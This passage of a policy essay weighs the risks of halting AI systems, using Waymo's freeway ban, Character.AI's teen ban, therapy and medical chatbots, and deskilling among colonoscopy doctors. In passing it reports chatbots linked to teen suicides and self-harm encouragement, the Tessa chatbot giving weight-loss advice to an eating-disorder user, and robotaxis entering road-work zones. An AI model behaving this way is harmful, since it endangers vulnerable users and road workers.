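The screening affects the result far more. Waymo's crash rate would have been 83% higher than that of human drivers if the researchers had counted all 372 of its driverless crashes, and 88% lower if they had counted only the 25 they were sure a person would report. Still, Waymo's true rate would match the human one only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, which seems unlikely. The federal data also record whether the police were involved, and by that cruder test about 180 of the 736 crashes would have counted instead of 159.

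The reduction was larger for crashes that injured someone, at 81%. Waymo had 14 of these, and another seven in which it was unclear whether anyone was hurt. If we count all the unclear cases as injuries, for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's rate is still about 75% lower. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They collided with cyclists 19% more often, but that figure is based on only three collisions, so the true rate could easily be lower than human drivers' rate.

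Earlier studies cited by Teoh and colleagues found similar reductions. In one, the crash rate of Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, was 64% lower than that of human drivers. In another, Waymo's crash rate was 55% lower.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo has analyzed its record over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo benefits from a favorable result, but its figure for injury crashes is almost the same as the Institute's.

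The 95% figure is less certain because it rests on so few Waymo crashes. Waymo puts the reduction at 55 crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about three. Three more Waymo crashes would have lowered the reduction to about 90%, which would still be very good.

Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. Human drivers in the Institute's data had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which works out to 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles. The study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. In 270 million miles, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes, which is still too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

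Waymo also keeps changing its cars and software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. Waymo drove more than four-fifths of its 270 million miles after the period the Institute studied. The newer software may well be better on average, but an update can also introduce a fault, and the one Waymo made after the May incidents failed to fix an existing one.

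Crash rates also miss much of what goes wrong, since a fleet could have an excellent crash record and still regularly drive into work zones. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle. According to Waymo, the November incidents on US 101 involved no collision or injury, so they would not count toward any of the rates above.

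### No freeway miles

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways between 2021 and 2024, so the Institute's researchers removed freeways from the human data. Almost half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, and none happened on roads with a limit above 45 mph. Of human drivers' police-reported crashes, 22% were on interstates and freeways.

Waymo's advantage on freeways could be larger or smaller than on streets. In 23 of its 64 crashes, vehicles hit each other from the side or at an angle, often the result of crossing or turning traffic, which freeways mostly lack. But a mistake at freeway speed is likely to do more damage, and Waymo's software has failed in freeway roadworks. The 68% reduction on streets can't be used to estimate a figure for freeways without freeway data.

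Waymo's own comparison with human drivers does not show how safe its cars are on freeways. In early 2026, Waymo said its human benchmarks covered surface streets, not freeways. Its headline crash reductions combine all its driving in five metropolitan areas.

### What freeway riders could do instead

The easiest fallback is another Waymo on a slower route over surface streets, where the company says it still provides more than half a million rides a week. At the Institute's rate, ten-mile street trips would have about 13 police-reportable crashes per million trips. Whether the order raised or lowered this rider's chance of a crash depends on how that rate compares with the rate for the freeway trip. Severity also matters, because freeway crashes tend to be worse.

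A rider in a hurry may call an Uber or Lyft instead, because a human driver can still take the freeway. The relevant comparison is then between Waymo and a paid driver on the same road, and paid drivers may be safer than the average driver. In the San Francisco study mentioned in the discussion of Cruise, Waymo's crash rate was only slightly lower than that of human-driven Ubers.

People who own a car could drive themselves, at a risk that depends heavily on the driver and their condition. The Los Angeles survey cited earlier suggests that many would have access to a private vehicle, but it was not a survey of Waymo's customers. Others may decide that a dinner across town is not worth an hour on city streets and stay home, which avoids the risk of a crash but means missing the dinner.

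Waymo's total of half a million weekly rides doesn't show how many of those riders would previously have taken a freeway. Its trip records could help estimate how many trips it lost. Eight of its 13 areas had no freeway service to lose, so if long trips fell in the other five after mid-November without a similar fall in those eight, the drop would give a fair estimate. Finding out how people made those trips instead would require a survey of riders or data from Uber and Lyft.

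### The break-even share for a halt on city streets

The Institute's rates are better suited to a different, hypothetical order that stopped Waymo on surface streets. The break-even share is Waymo's crash rate divided by that of human drivers:

1.28 / 4.06 ≈ 32%

If more than 32% of the abandoned miles moved to average human drivers, crashes would rise. For example, Waymo would have about 13 crashes in 10 million miles. If 70% of those miles moved to human drivers and the rest were not driven, there would be about 28 crashes.

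The threshold is 24% in Phoenix and 29% in Los Angeles, but 65% in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on only 25 crashes, so the true threshold there could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 96%.

#### Empty miles

These shares assume that one mile in a human-driven car replaces one mile driven by a Waymo. But a robotaxi also drives without passengers, on its way to a pickup or while waiting for a request. If the service stopped, those miles would disappear too, and a rider who switched to a private car would not replace them. If e is the share of Waymo's miles that are empty, carrying a passenger one mile takes 1 / (1 − e) miles of driving, so

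break-even share = (Waymo's rate / human rate) / (1 − e)

The Institute found that 31 of the 64 cars in Waymo's crashes were empty. The share of miles driven empty could be quite different, so the table uses two hypothetical values for it.

| Break-even share if riders switch to private cars | No empty miles | 25% empty | 40% empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes, four cities | 32% | 42% | 53% |
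| Injury crashes, four cities | 19% | 25% | 31% |
| All crashes, San Francisco | 65% | 87% | Over 100% |

With 40% of Waymo's miles driven empty, a halt in San Francisco could not increase total crashes even if every rider switched to a private car, but it could increase injuries. Waymo's rate of injury crashes in the city was about a quarter of the human rate. With the same proportion of empty miles, injury crashes would increase if more than about 41% of riders switched to private cars. This estimate is based on only five injury crashes.

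Empty cars have lowered Waymo's injury rate because they have no occupants to hurt. Teoh and colleagues note that 25 of the 31 empty cars were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 18 of the 33 occupied cars. They consider the lower injury rate a real benefit to the public, but point out that robotaxis could cancel or reverse it by adding traffic.

The adjustment matters much less if riders switch to Uber or Lyft, whose drivers also travel without passengers between rides. If their share of empty miles matched Waymo's, the two effects would cancel out and the break-even share would return to 32%.

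#### Who would be driving

The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend using it because it reflects how people actually drive, but they caution that a robotaxi that beats it isn't necessarily "safe."

If Waymo's riders switched to drivers with half the average crash rate, the break-even share would be 63% before adjusting for empty miles. If 40% of Waymo's miles were empty, the share would exceed 100%, so the switch could not increase the number of crashes. If the replacement drivers had twice the average crash rate, the break-even share would be 16%, or 26% with the same proportion of empty miles.

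About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This is weak evidence that people use Waymo more at night, when the alternative is more likely to be a tired or drunk driver. But the study doesn't break down mileage by time of day, so the difference could also mean that Waymo's cars do relatively worse in the dark.

### The state's case

The DMV acted after a repair had failed. Groveman said the November incidents followed a "prior restriction" and corrective action over the events of May. After the May events, the state could reasonably expect a recall to fix the problem. By November, letting the cars stay on freeways during another repair would have meant relying on a process that had just failed to prevent the same kind of problem.

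The absence of injuries is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose ten cars had entered closures without hitting anyone. The chance of hitting someone each time could still be as high as 26%, because even at that rate, ten cars in a row would hit no one 5% of the time. A car that drives into a work zone at speed could also hit several people at once.

Groveman mentioned the construction workers in these zones. Unlike riders, who accept some risk in return for the trip, the workers never agreed to any. Regulators often give extra weight to risks people did not choose, and the DMV had good reason to do so here.

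But human drivers also sometimes crash into work zones and endanger road workers. If the order moves riders into human-driven cars on the same freeway, it replaces one danger to the workers with another. To compare the two, researchers would need to know how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each enter a closure per thousand closures they pass. Waymo may well do worse on this measure even if it is safer on the freeway overall.

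A long halt could lead to more injuries if Waymo's safety advantage on streets extends to freeways. If the halt moved a million freeway miles a week to human drivers, and the Institute's street rates for injury crashes applied there, human drivers would have about 1.5 injury crashes a week where Waymo would have had 0.3. That would add about five a month, and the halt would have to prevent at least as much harm to be worthwhile on those terms. Both assumptions are invented, and the increase would be much smaller if most riders stayed with Waymo on slower roads.

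Because the ban covers only freeways, Waymo can keep driving on the streets where its record is strongest, which limits this harm. Waymo itself chose to stop freeway rides outside California, and the same software could also have failed at roadworks in Phoenix or Miami. Tests with specialists behind the wheel let Waymo work on the fault without relying on the software alone to avoid road crews. The DMV will then have to judge whether the new repair works better than the one that allowed the cars back on freeways in July.

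## Chatbots and medical AI: what users and doctors fall back on

People who lose access to a robotaxi usually take some other vehicle, and researchers know roughly how often most vehicles crash. People who lose a chatbot they used for company, therapy or medical advice may turn to a friend, a clinician, a web search or another chatbot, or they may keep the problem to themselves. Hardly anyone has measured how often they choose each. When a hospital stops using medical AI, patients depend on their doctors' unaided skill, which may have declined while the doctors were using the AI.

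### Lawsuits and restrictions

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) links his death to a mental breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, where people talk to characters created by other users. His mother sued the company, and other families followed. Character.AI settled several of the suits in early 2026, so no court decided whether its chatbots had caused the harm. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, in the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI.

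Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025, that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day.

Laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots vary. In August 2025, Illinois banned anyone from offering therapy conducted by an AI system, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for paperwork and similar support. California's law, in force since January 2026, allows companion chatbots but requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, forbid companies to encourage emotional dependence or to offer minors virtual partners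 or relatives, according to *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois law doesn't stop anyone from discussing their problems with a general chatbot. Slingshot AI, which makes a therapy app called Ash, blocked the app in Illinois and complained that the law had removed apps like Ash while leaving less regulated chatbots alone, the Associated Press reported in September 2025. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was right that people who lose a therapy app can still turn to ChatGPT.

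Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after facing lawsuits and losing its teenage users. Its service was also very expensive to run. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January through August, while revenue was a little over $5.3 million a month, or about $42 million over the eight months. That leaves a loss of about $14 million before paying any staff or lawyers. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company told the court that legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

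Adult users haven't lost Character.ai so far. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would close the platform if it received no suitable bid. It has since accepted a bid of over $32 million from a buyer that plans to keep the platform running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is due on December 7 and 8.

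### Where the teenagers went

No published study has followed Character.AI's teenage users from before the ban to after it. State attorneys general say that 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million American accounts belong to minors. That figure is only a rough estimate of how many teenagers the ban affected, since many accounts are probably inactive and some teenagers give a false age.

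Teenagers who lie about their age may still be using Character.AI despite the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the service, describes its age checks as weak and easy to get around. Character.AI had previously given teenagers a version that restricted romantic and mature conversations. Teenagers who now pass as adults would lose that protection, so the ban could have increased their risk without reducing their use.

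Others looked for a replacement chatbot. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives, and smaller developers who set out to attract them. One small platform, Seewa.AI, lets users upload photos and had tagged about a third of those photos as "intimate." Such a service may well be more dangerous than the one the teenagers had to leave. The threads don't show how many teenagers found another chatbot or which they chose.

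Many teenagers already used a better-known chatbot. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey shortly before the ban, 64% of US teenagers said they used chatbots. ChatGPT was by far the most popular, at 59%, and only 9% used Character.AI.

A user who moves from one chatbot to another has not given up AI, so the move does not count as reversion. The earlier formula can still estimate the change in harm if the second chatbot's harm rate replaces that of a friend or therapist. Someone who has watched a chatbot fail may come to distrust all of them, as the experiments on algorithmic transference suggest. But teenagers whom a company locks out have less reason to avoid other chatbots, because they lost access without losing confidence.

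Chinese users reacted similarly when companies withdrew user-created companions before the new rules took effect. Yuan and colleagues analyzed 89 posts and 3,430 comments and replies on the social network RedNote. Users copied their conversations to other services, rebuilt their companions with other AI models, or kept their old accounts, hoping the companions would return. One said a companion seemed like "someone different" after being moved to a new platform. A few gave up, including one who described saying goodbye and relying on themselves.

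The researchers searched for terms such as "chat-history export" and "AI agent revival," which favors people trying to keep a companion over people who simply left. The study therefore can't provide a diversion share. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) can't provide one either, though some users in it said they had abandoned platforms after earlier restrictions.

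Sales figures don't help much either. PYMNTS puts mobile revenue from companion apps at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure three years earlier. Demand for AI companions has clearly continued despite the lawsuits, but most of those three years came before the ban, and the total includes adults.

### Distress after losing a companion

Before the ban took effect, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that children might harm themselves if they lost an AI companion too quickly, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*. In *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), Do, Yuan and colleagues looked for signs of such distress in online discussions. They identified 30 occasions when a company withdrew, restricted or changed an AI companion. For 19 of these, they examined about 7.1 million posts and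 comments in Reddit communities devoted to the service, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used software to classify the language of each post and comment, and used three unrelated communities to check for wider trends.

After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. These are relative increases, so if 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, the share would have risen to about 2.2%. The rise was considerably larger when the change took away something users relied on for the relationship. Loneliness rose less when the company offered help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations.

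It's hard to tell from these figures how much harm occurred. The software recognizes words, so when a company restricts its service because of a suicide, users' discussion of that suicide can raise the figures. Among changes that left the companion available, the study included only those with a documented negative reaction, so the average probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary change. People who were better off without their companion had little reason to post about it. The study is still a good reason to take the bioethicist's warning seriously, especially since the posts cover only the first two weeks.

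### Whether the chatbot was safer than the fallback

The lawsuits can't show how dangerous Character.AI was for the average teenager. Suppose 2.1 million teenagers used it and their suicide rate matched that of American teenagers generally, roughly 6 in 100,000 a year. About 126 users would then die by suicide each year even if the chatbots had no effect. A dozen lawsuits could therefore arise whether the service raised the risk, lowered it or left it unchanged. The conversations are better evidence about individual cases, because they can show a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to respond to a plea for help. A company has reason to fix such failures whatever its chatbots' average effect on suicide risk.

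In experiments comparing chatbots with some likely fallbacks, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. On that evidence, a lonely person who switches from a chatbot to videos is worse off, at least in the short term.

The longer-term evidence is less favorable. Do and colleagues cite a longitudinal experiment in which heavier chatbot users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, although lonely people may use chatbots more. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had judged likely to come from teenagers. The posters described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also dependence,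 neglected schoolwork and unwanted sexual role-play. A ban could easily help some of these users and hurt others.

#### Therapy

The strongest evidence for a therapy chatbot comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025), which tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. The researchers recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

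The trial compared Therabot with going without, which is a realistic fallback for people who can't afford a therapist or find one with an opening. It doesn't show how Therabot compares with a therapist. *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025) compared a different chatbot with therapists among 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Anxiety fell by 45% to 50% in those who saw a therapist three times a week, and by 30% to 35% in those who used the chatbot. Few people can see a therapist that often, so the gap in ordinary life may be smaller.

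Neither result shows that a companion app is safe. Researchers read Therabot's conversations and intervened 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate chatbot response, or about once for every four users. At that rate, an app with a million users would need more than 260,000 interventions. Therabot's designers had also trained it on examples of good therapy and tested it for years, whereas a companion app may earn more the longer people keep talking.

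#### Medical decisions

For medical advice, the obvious fallback from a chatbot is a web search. In the Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine.

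When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used the models, and named a relevant condition more often.

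Much of the models' knowledge did not reach participants in conversation. Participants left out important symptoms, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

On these results, the break-even share is about 100%, so a scare that sent all these people back to search engines would not have led to more wrong decisions. But this conclusion applies to models from 2024 and to people working through hypothetical illnesses. Current models are far more capable, and one that reliably asked about missing symptoms could do much better than a web search. A good exam score wouldn't prove that it helped people more than a search would, because the models in this study also performed well when tested without users.

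### Polish doctors without their AI

Doctors who lose an AI system fall back on their own abilities. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined whether those abilities had changed among doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics began using AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors then used it for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date.

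The researchers compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. Their main measure was the share of patients in whom doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma.

| Period | AI used | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

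Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop was not due to beginners who had never learned to work without AI.

The difference could matter a good deal to patients. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, found that patients' risk of later developing bowel cancer was 3% lower for each additional percentage point in their doctor's detection rate. If that relationship is causal, a drop of 6 points raises the risk by about 20%.

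Lost skill is one explanation for the drop, but the clinics also became much busier. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and hurried doctors may miss more adenomas. The patients also differed between the two periods, and some in the second may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex.

The results with AI strengthen these doubts. Such software usually raises detection in randomized trials, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with it than before they had it. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. But if detection did fall in both groups, workload or a change in patients could explain it at least as well as lost skill. A better study would follow doctors over the same months at clinics that had adopted the software and at similar clinics that had not.

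Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen and looked less carefully when the AI was off. That would be just as bad for patients, but probably easier to reverse.

### Experiments on skill

Randomized experiments outside medicine give clearer evidence that people can do worse after losing access to AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. The chatbot raised their practice scores by 48%, but on an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

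*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar among 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz on the library, compared with 67% for those without one.

In both experiments, people failed to acquire a skill, whereas the Polish doctors may have lost one they already had. The experiments are therefore more relevant to medical trainees. A doctor who has always had a polyp detector may never learn to work well without it, in which case breaks from the software would not restore the skill.

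### How lost skill raises the cost of reversion

The earlier formula treats the fallback's harm rate as fixed, but that rate rises if doctors become less skilled while they use AI. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors miss 50 growths per 1,000 examinations with AI. Doctors who have never used it miss 70, and those who have come to rely on it miss 90 when it is withdrawn. Withdrawal therefore adds 40 missed growths per 1,000 examinations and leaves the hospital missing 20 more than if it had never bought the system. A forecast based on the original trials would predict an increase of only 20, because it would assume that doctors without AI still miss 70.

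Buying the system may still have been worthwhile, because it prevented 20 misses per 1,000 examinations for as long as the hospital used it. If the doctors need six months to recover their skill, and examine patients at the same rate throughout, the hospital still has fewer misses overall as long as it used the AI for more than six months. Adoption looks much worse if the system fails soon after the doctors come to depend on it, or if a generation of trainees has never worked without it.

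Something similar could happen to people who use chatbots for company. A teenager who has spent a year confiding in a chatbot instead of friends may have fewer friends left to confide in when the service closes.

An organization can also close the human service that users would fall back on. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, decided to close its helpline, where staff and volunteers answered people with eating disorders. The charity also offered a chatbot called Tessa. Days before the helpline was due to close, a user reported that Tessa had given her advice on losing weight, and the charity took it offline. It closed the helpline anyway, so people seeking its help could no longer use either service.

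## How safety policy should weigh the risk of reversion

A regulator deciding whether to halt an AI system should consider what its users will do instead. But any company facing a halt can claim that its users would switch to something more dangerous, whether or not that is true. Regulators therefore need a way to test that claim. They also need ways to deal with a dangerous fault without pushing users toward a worse alternative.

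### Weighing one risk against another

Risk-risk analysis means weighing the risk a measure reduces against the risks it creates or increases. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out the method in their 1995 edited book, *Risk vs. Risk*. They use "target risk" for the danger a regulator wants to reduce and "countervailing risk" for any danger the measure adds. When California took Waymo off freeways, the target risk was that a driverless car would hit road workers or police, and the countervailing risk was that riders would crash in other cars.

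*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) illustrates the method with airbags. By 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives in the United States and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag could do better on both counts, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" solution.

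Wiener thinks regulators neglect countervailing risks partly because each agency handles only some hazards. The FAA was unusual in counting road deaths when it decided not to require infant seats on planes.

Many environmentalists distrusted this kind of analysis because they thought it blocked useful rules. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, Esty recounts that the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped risk from the agency's guiding principles, reportedly at the urging of environmental groups. Wiener denied any hostility to regulation and thought US risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm.

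*The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) identifies a more specific bias, in which analysts look for a rule's harmful side effects and overlook its beneficial ones. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for example, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. After an AI incident, the equivalent benefit is any repair that a halt forces the company to make. An analysis that counts the riders who switch to driving but ignores the repair is biased in the company's favor.

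### Stricter rules for newer risks

Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that US law treats new risks more strictly than old ones. For old risks, such as cars and coal, agencies set standards, and courts reject a standard if the agency can't show a real danger. For new risks, such as drugs and nuclear plants, agencies screen products, so nobody may sell or operate one until they have shown it is safe. When the evidence is unclear, the old product stays in use while the new one waits, even if the new one is safer.

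The cost of screening can also keep a safe product off the market. If the tests for a new pesticide cost $20 million and its maker expects to earn only $19 million from it, the maker will never apply. Huber thinks politicians tolerate such losses because the people who would have benefited don't know what they are missing.

Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, describes nearly the opposite problem. Agencies need evidence to justify a rule, so they put off regulating a new technology while its effects are uncertain. By the time they have the evidence, the industry has become powerful enough to resist. His examples are fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars.

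Both can be right, because Huber's complaint is about products that need permission in advance, and Wansley's is about products that companies may sell until an agency objects. Waymo needs a California permit, so the state could take its cars off freeways without showing that they crashed more often than human drivers. The state would never ban all human drivers from freeways because a few had driven into roadworks. The difference in treatment is partly fair, since Waymo's cars all run the same software. Huber's complaint hardly applies to chatbots, which companies released to hundreds of millions of people without needing a license.

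### The argument in four premises

Anyone who opposes a halt or alarming publicity because of reversion is relying on four premises:

1. The AI system is safer than the fallback for the uses people would give up.
2. The halt or publicity would make people switch to that fallback.
3. The switch would cause more harm than the halt or publicity prevents.
4. No other measure would prevent the AI system's harm without causing the switch.

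If all four are true, the regulator should leave the system running. If a better measure exists, the regulator should use it instead of doing nothing.

#### Is the AI system safer?

The company that runs an AI system usually holds most of the evidence about its safety. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) calls Waymo's data one of the most extensive public views of self-driving safety, but notes that Waymo reports the data itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could check only Waymo's record, because competitors don't publish their driverless mileage.

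Some company safety figures compare groups that are too different. According to *Selling AI* in Issues in Science and Technology, Tesla responded to a fatal crash in California by announcing that if all the world's cars were as safe as its own, there would be about 900,000 fewer road deaths each year, out of 1.25 million. But Teslas are recent, expensive cars, and the world total includes people in old cars and on motorcycles. The comparison is therefore almost no evidence that Tesla's software drives better than a person.

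A regulator can refuse to consider the risk of reversion until the company hands over its crash and mileage data. A company with a good record has good reason to agree. But demanding complete proof of safety before release would be unreasonable. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), quotes 2016 research that found self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

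*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) addresses how to decide whether to deploy a self-driving car before anyone can prove that it is safer than a human driver. It proposes also considering the company's engineering quality, safety culture and how well it learns from problems on the road. Such evidence is harder to compare than crash rates, but it can reveal danger earlier. Investigators might have noticed Uber's weak safety culture before its test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

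#### Would people switch?

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, welcomed the Insurance Institute's findings. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, warned against "overreactions caused by a single viral video." A regulator could overreact this way, but there is little evidence that riders do. Waymo kept growing despite a series of embarrassing videos, and surveys found no jump in fear after the Cruise crash.

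A halt takes the service away from everyone, not just the people who are afraid of it. Regulators still have to find out what people do instead. The FAA never asked families what they would do if they had to buy a seat for their infant. During a halt, a regulator could require the company to survey its riders about how they are traveling, which would cost little and take a few days.

#### Is the switch worse than the harm it prevents?

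A casualty total can hide who gets hurt. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that self-driving cars replace all human drivers and cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 are children hit in school crosswalks by speeding cars that ran red lights. Koopman expects the public would reject this outcome and thinks it would have good reason to.

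He calls such a pattern a "risk hot spot." He would require the cars to meet all of several minimum standards rather than judge them by one total. For example, they would have to be at least as safe as human drivers on average and not shift substantial risk onto any particular group of road users. *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* likewise treats the distribution of risk as partly a matter of justice.

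Koopman's requirements could increase deaths if regulators enforced them strictly. In the imagined case, banning the cars would protect the children but bring back 40,000 deaths a year. The example is persuasive largely because the fault looks easy to fix. A company that can build a driverless car can presumably make it stop at red lights, so the real alternative to 10,000 deaths is far fewer, not 40,000.

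Waymo's freeway driving may concentrate risk on road workers. According to Sataua, the company reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have. That is good evidence that Waymo hasn't shifted risk onto pedestrians in general, but a crew working behind a row of cones faces a different danger from someone crossing a street.

#### Is there a better measure?

*Selling AI* argues that when companies talk about lives saved, they focus attention on deaths alone and crowd out discussion of other policies. Public transport is another way to save lives on the road. Koopman points out that it is safer per passenger mile than driving, and that cheap robotaxis could draw people away from it.

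Alternatives such as a new rail line are relevant when a city plans its transport for the next decade. They help much less when a regulator must decide this week whether to halt a robotaxi service, because the line won't be ready in time for the riders who lose the service. The regulator then needs options it can use immediately, such as barring the cars from one type of road or putting a specialist behind the wheel.

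### The comparison with drug trials

Schneier describes an objection from a writer who co-wrote *Driving Intelligence*, a book on self-driving cars. The writer argues that if a new drug killed people in a trial, the company could not excuse itself by saying that "people would die from cancer anyway." On this view, a robotaxi company can't excuse deaths by pointing out that human drivers kill people too.

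Several of Schneier's readers replied that this misunderstands drug trials. Researchers expect some patients in a cancer trial to die, so they compare deaths among those who receive the drug with deaths in a control group, and stop the trial if the drug is doing more harm than good. But doctors also end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and a neurosurgeon whom Schneier also quotes thinks self-driving cars have reached that point.

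Drug trials have protections that robotaxis mostly lack. Patients consent to take part, researchers assign treatments at random, and an independent committee can usually see the results and stop the trial. Pedestrians haven't consented to robotaxis, and a robotaxi company chooses where its cars drive and usually reports its own results. These differences are a good reason to demand independent checks, but the death rate of human drivers is still relevant.

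A company can be responsible for a death even if its system should stay in use. A low average crash rate might justify keeping a fleet on the road, but it wouldn't excuse a decision like Uber's to have its software delay emergency braking by one second.

### Secrecy and the pressure to fix faults

A company might hide alarming news to keep people from switching to something more dangerous. This could prevent harm in a single case, but it risks a larger backlash if someone finds out. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cause a backlash with 9 extra injuries, while hiding it and being found out would cause one with 45. Hiding the incident then does more harm on average if the chance of discovery is above 20%, even before counting the people hurt because nobody outside the company knew about the fault.

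A company is badly placed to judge the risk of reversion because it benefits from not disclosing incidents. Concealment also undermines the claim that its system is safer, since nobody can calculate a reliable incident rate from an incomplete record. When California suspended Cruise, one reason it gave was that the company had misrepresented safety information.

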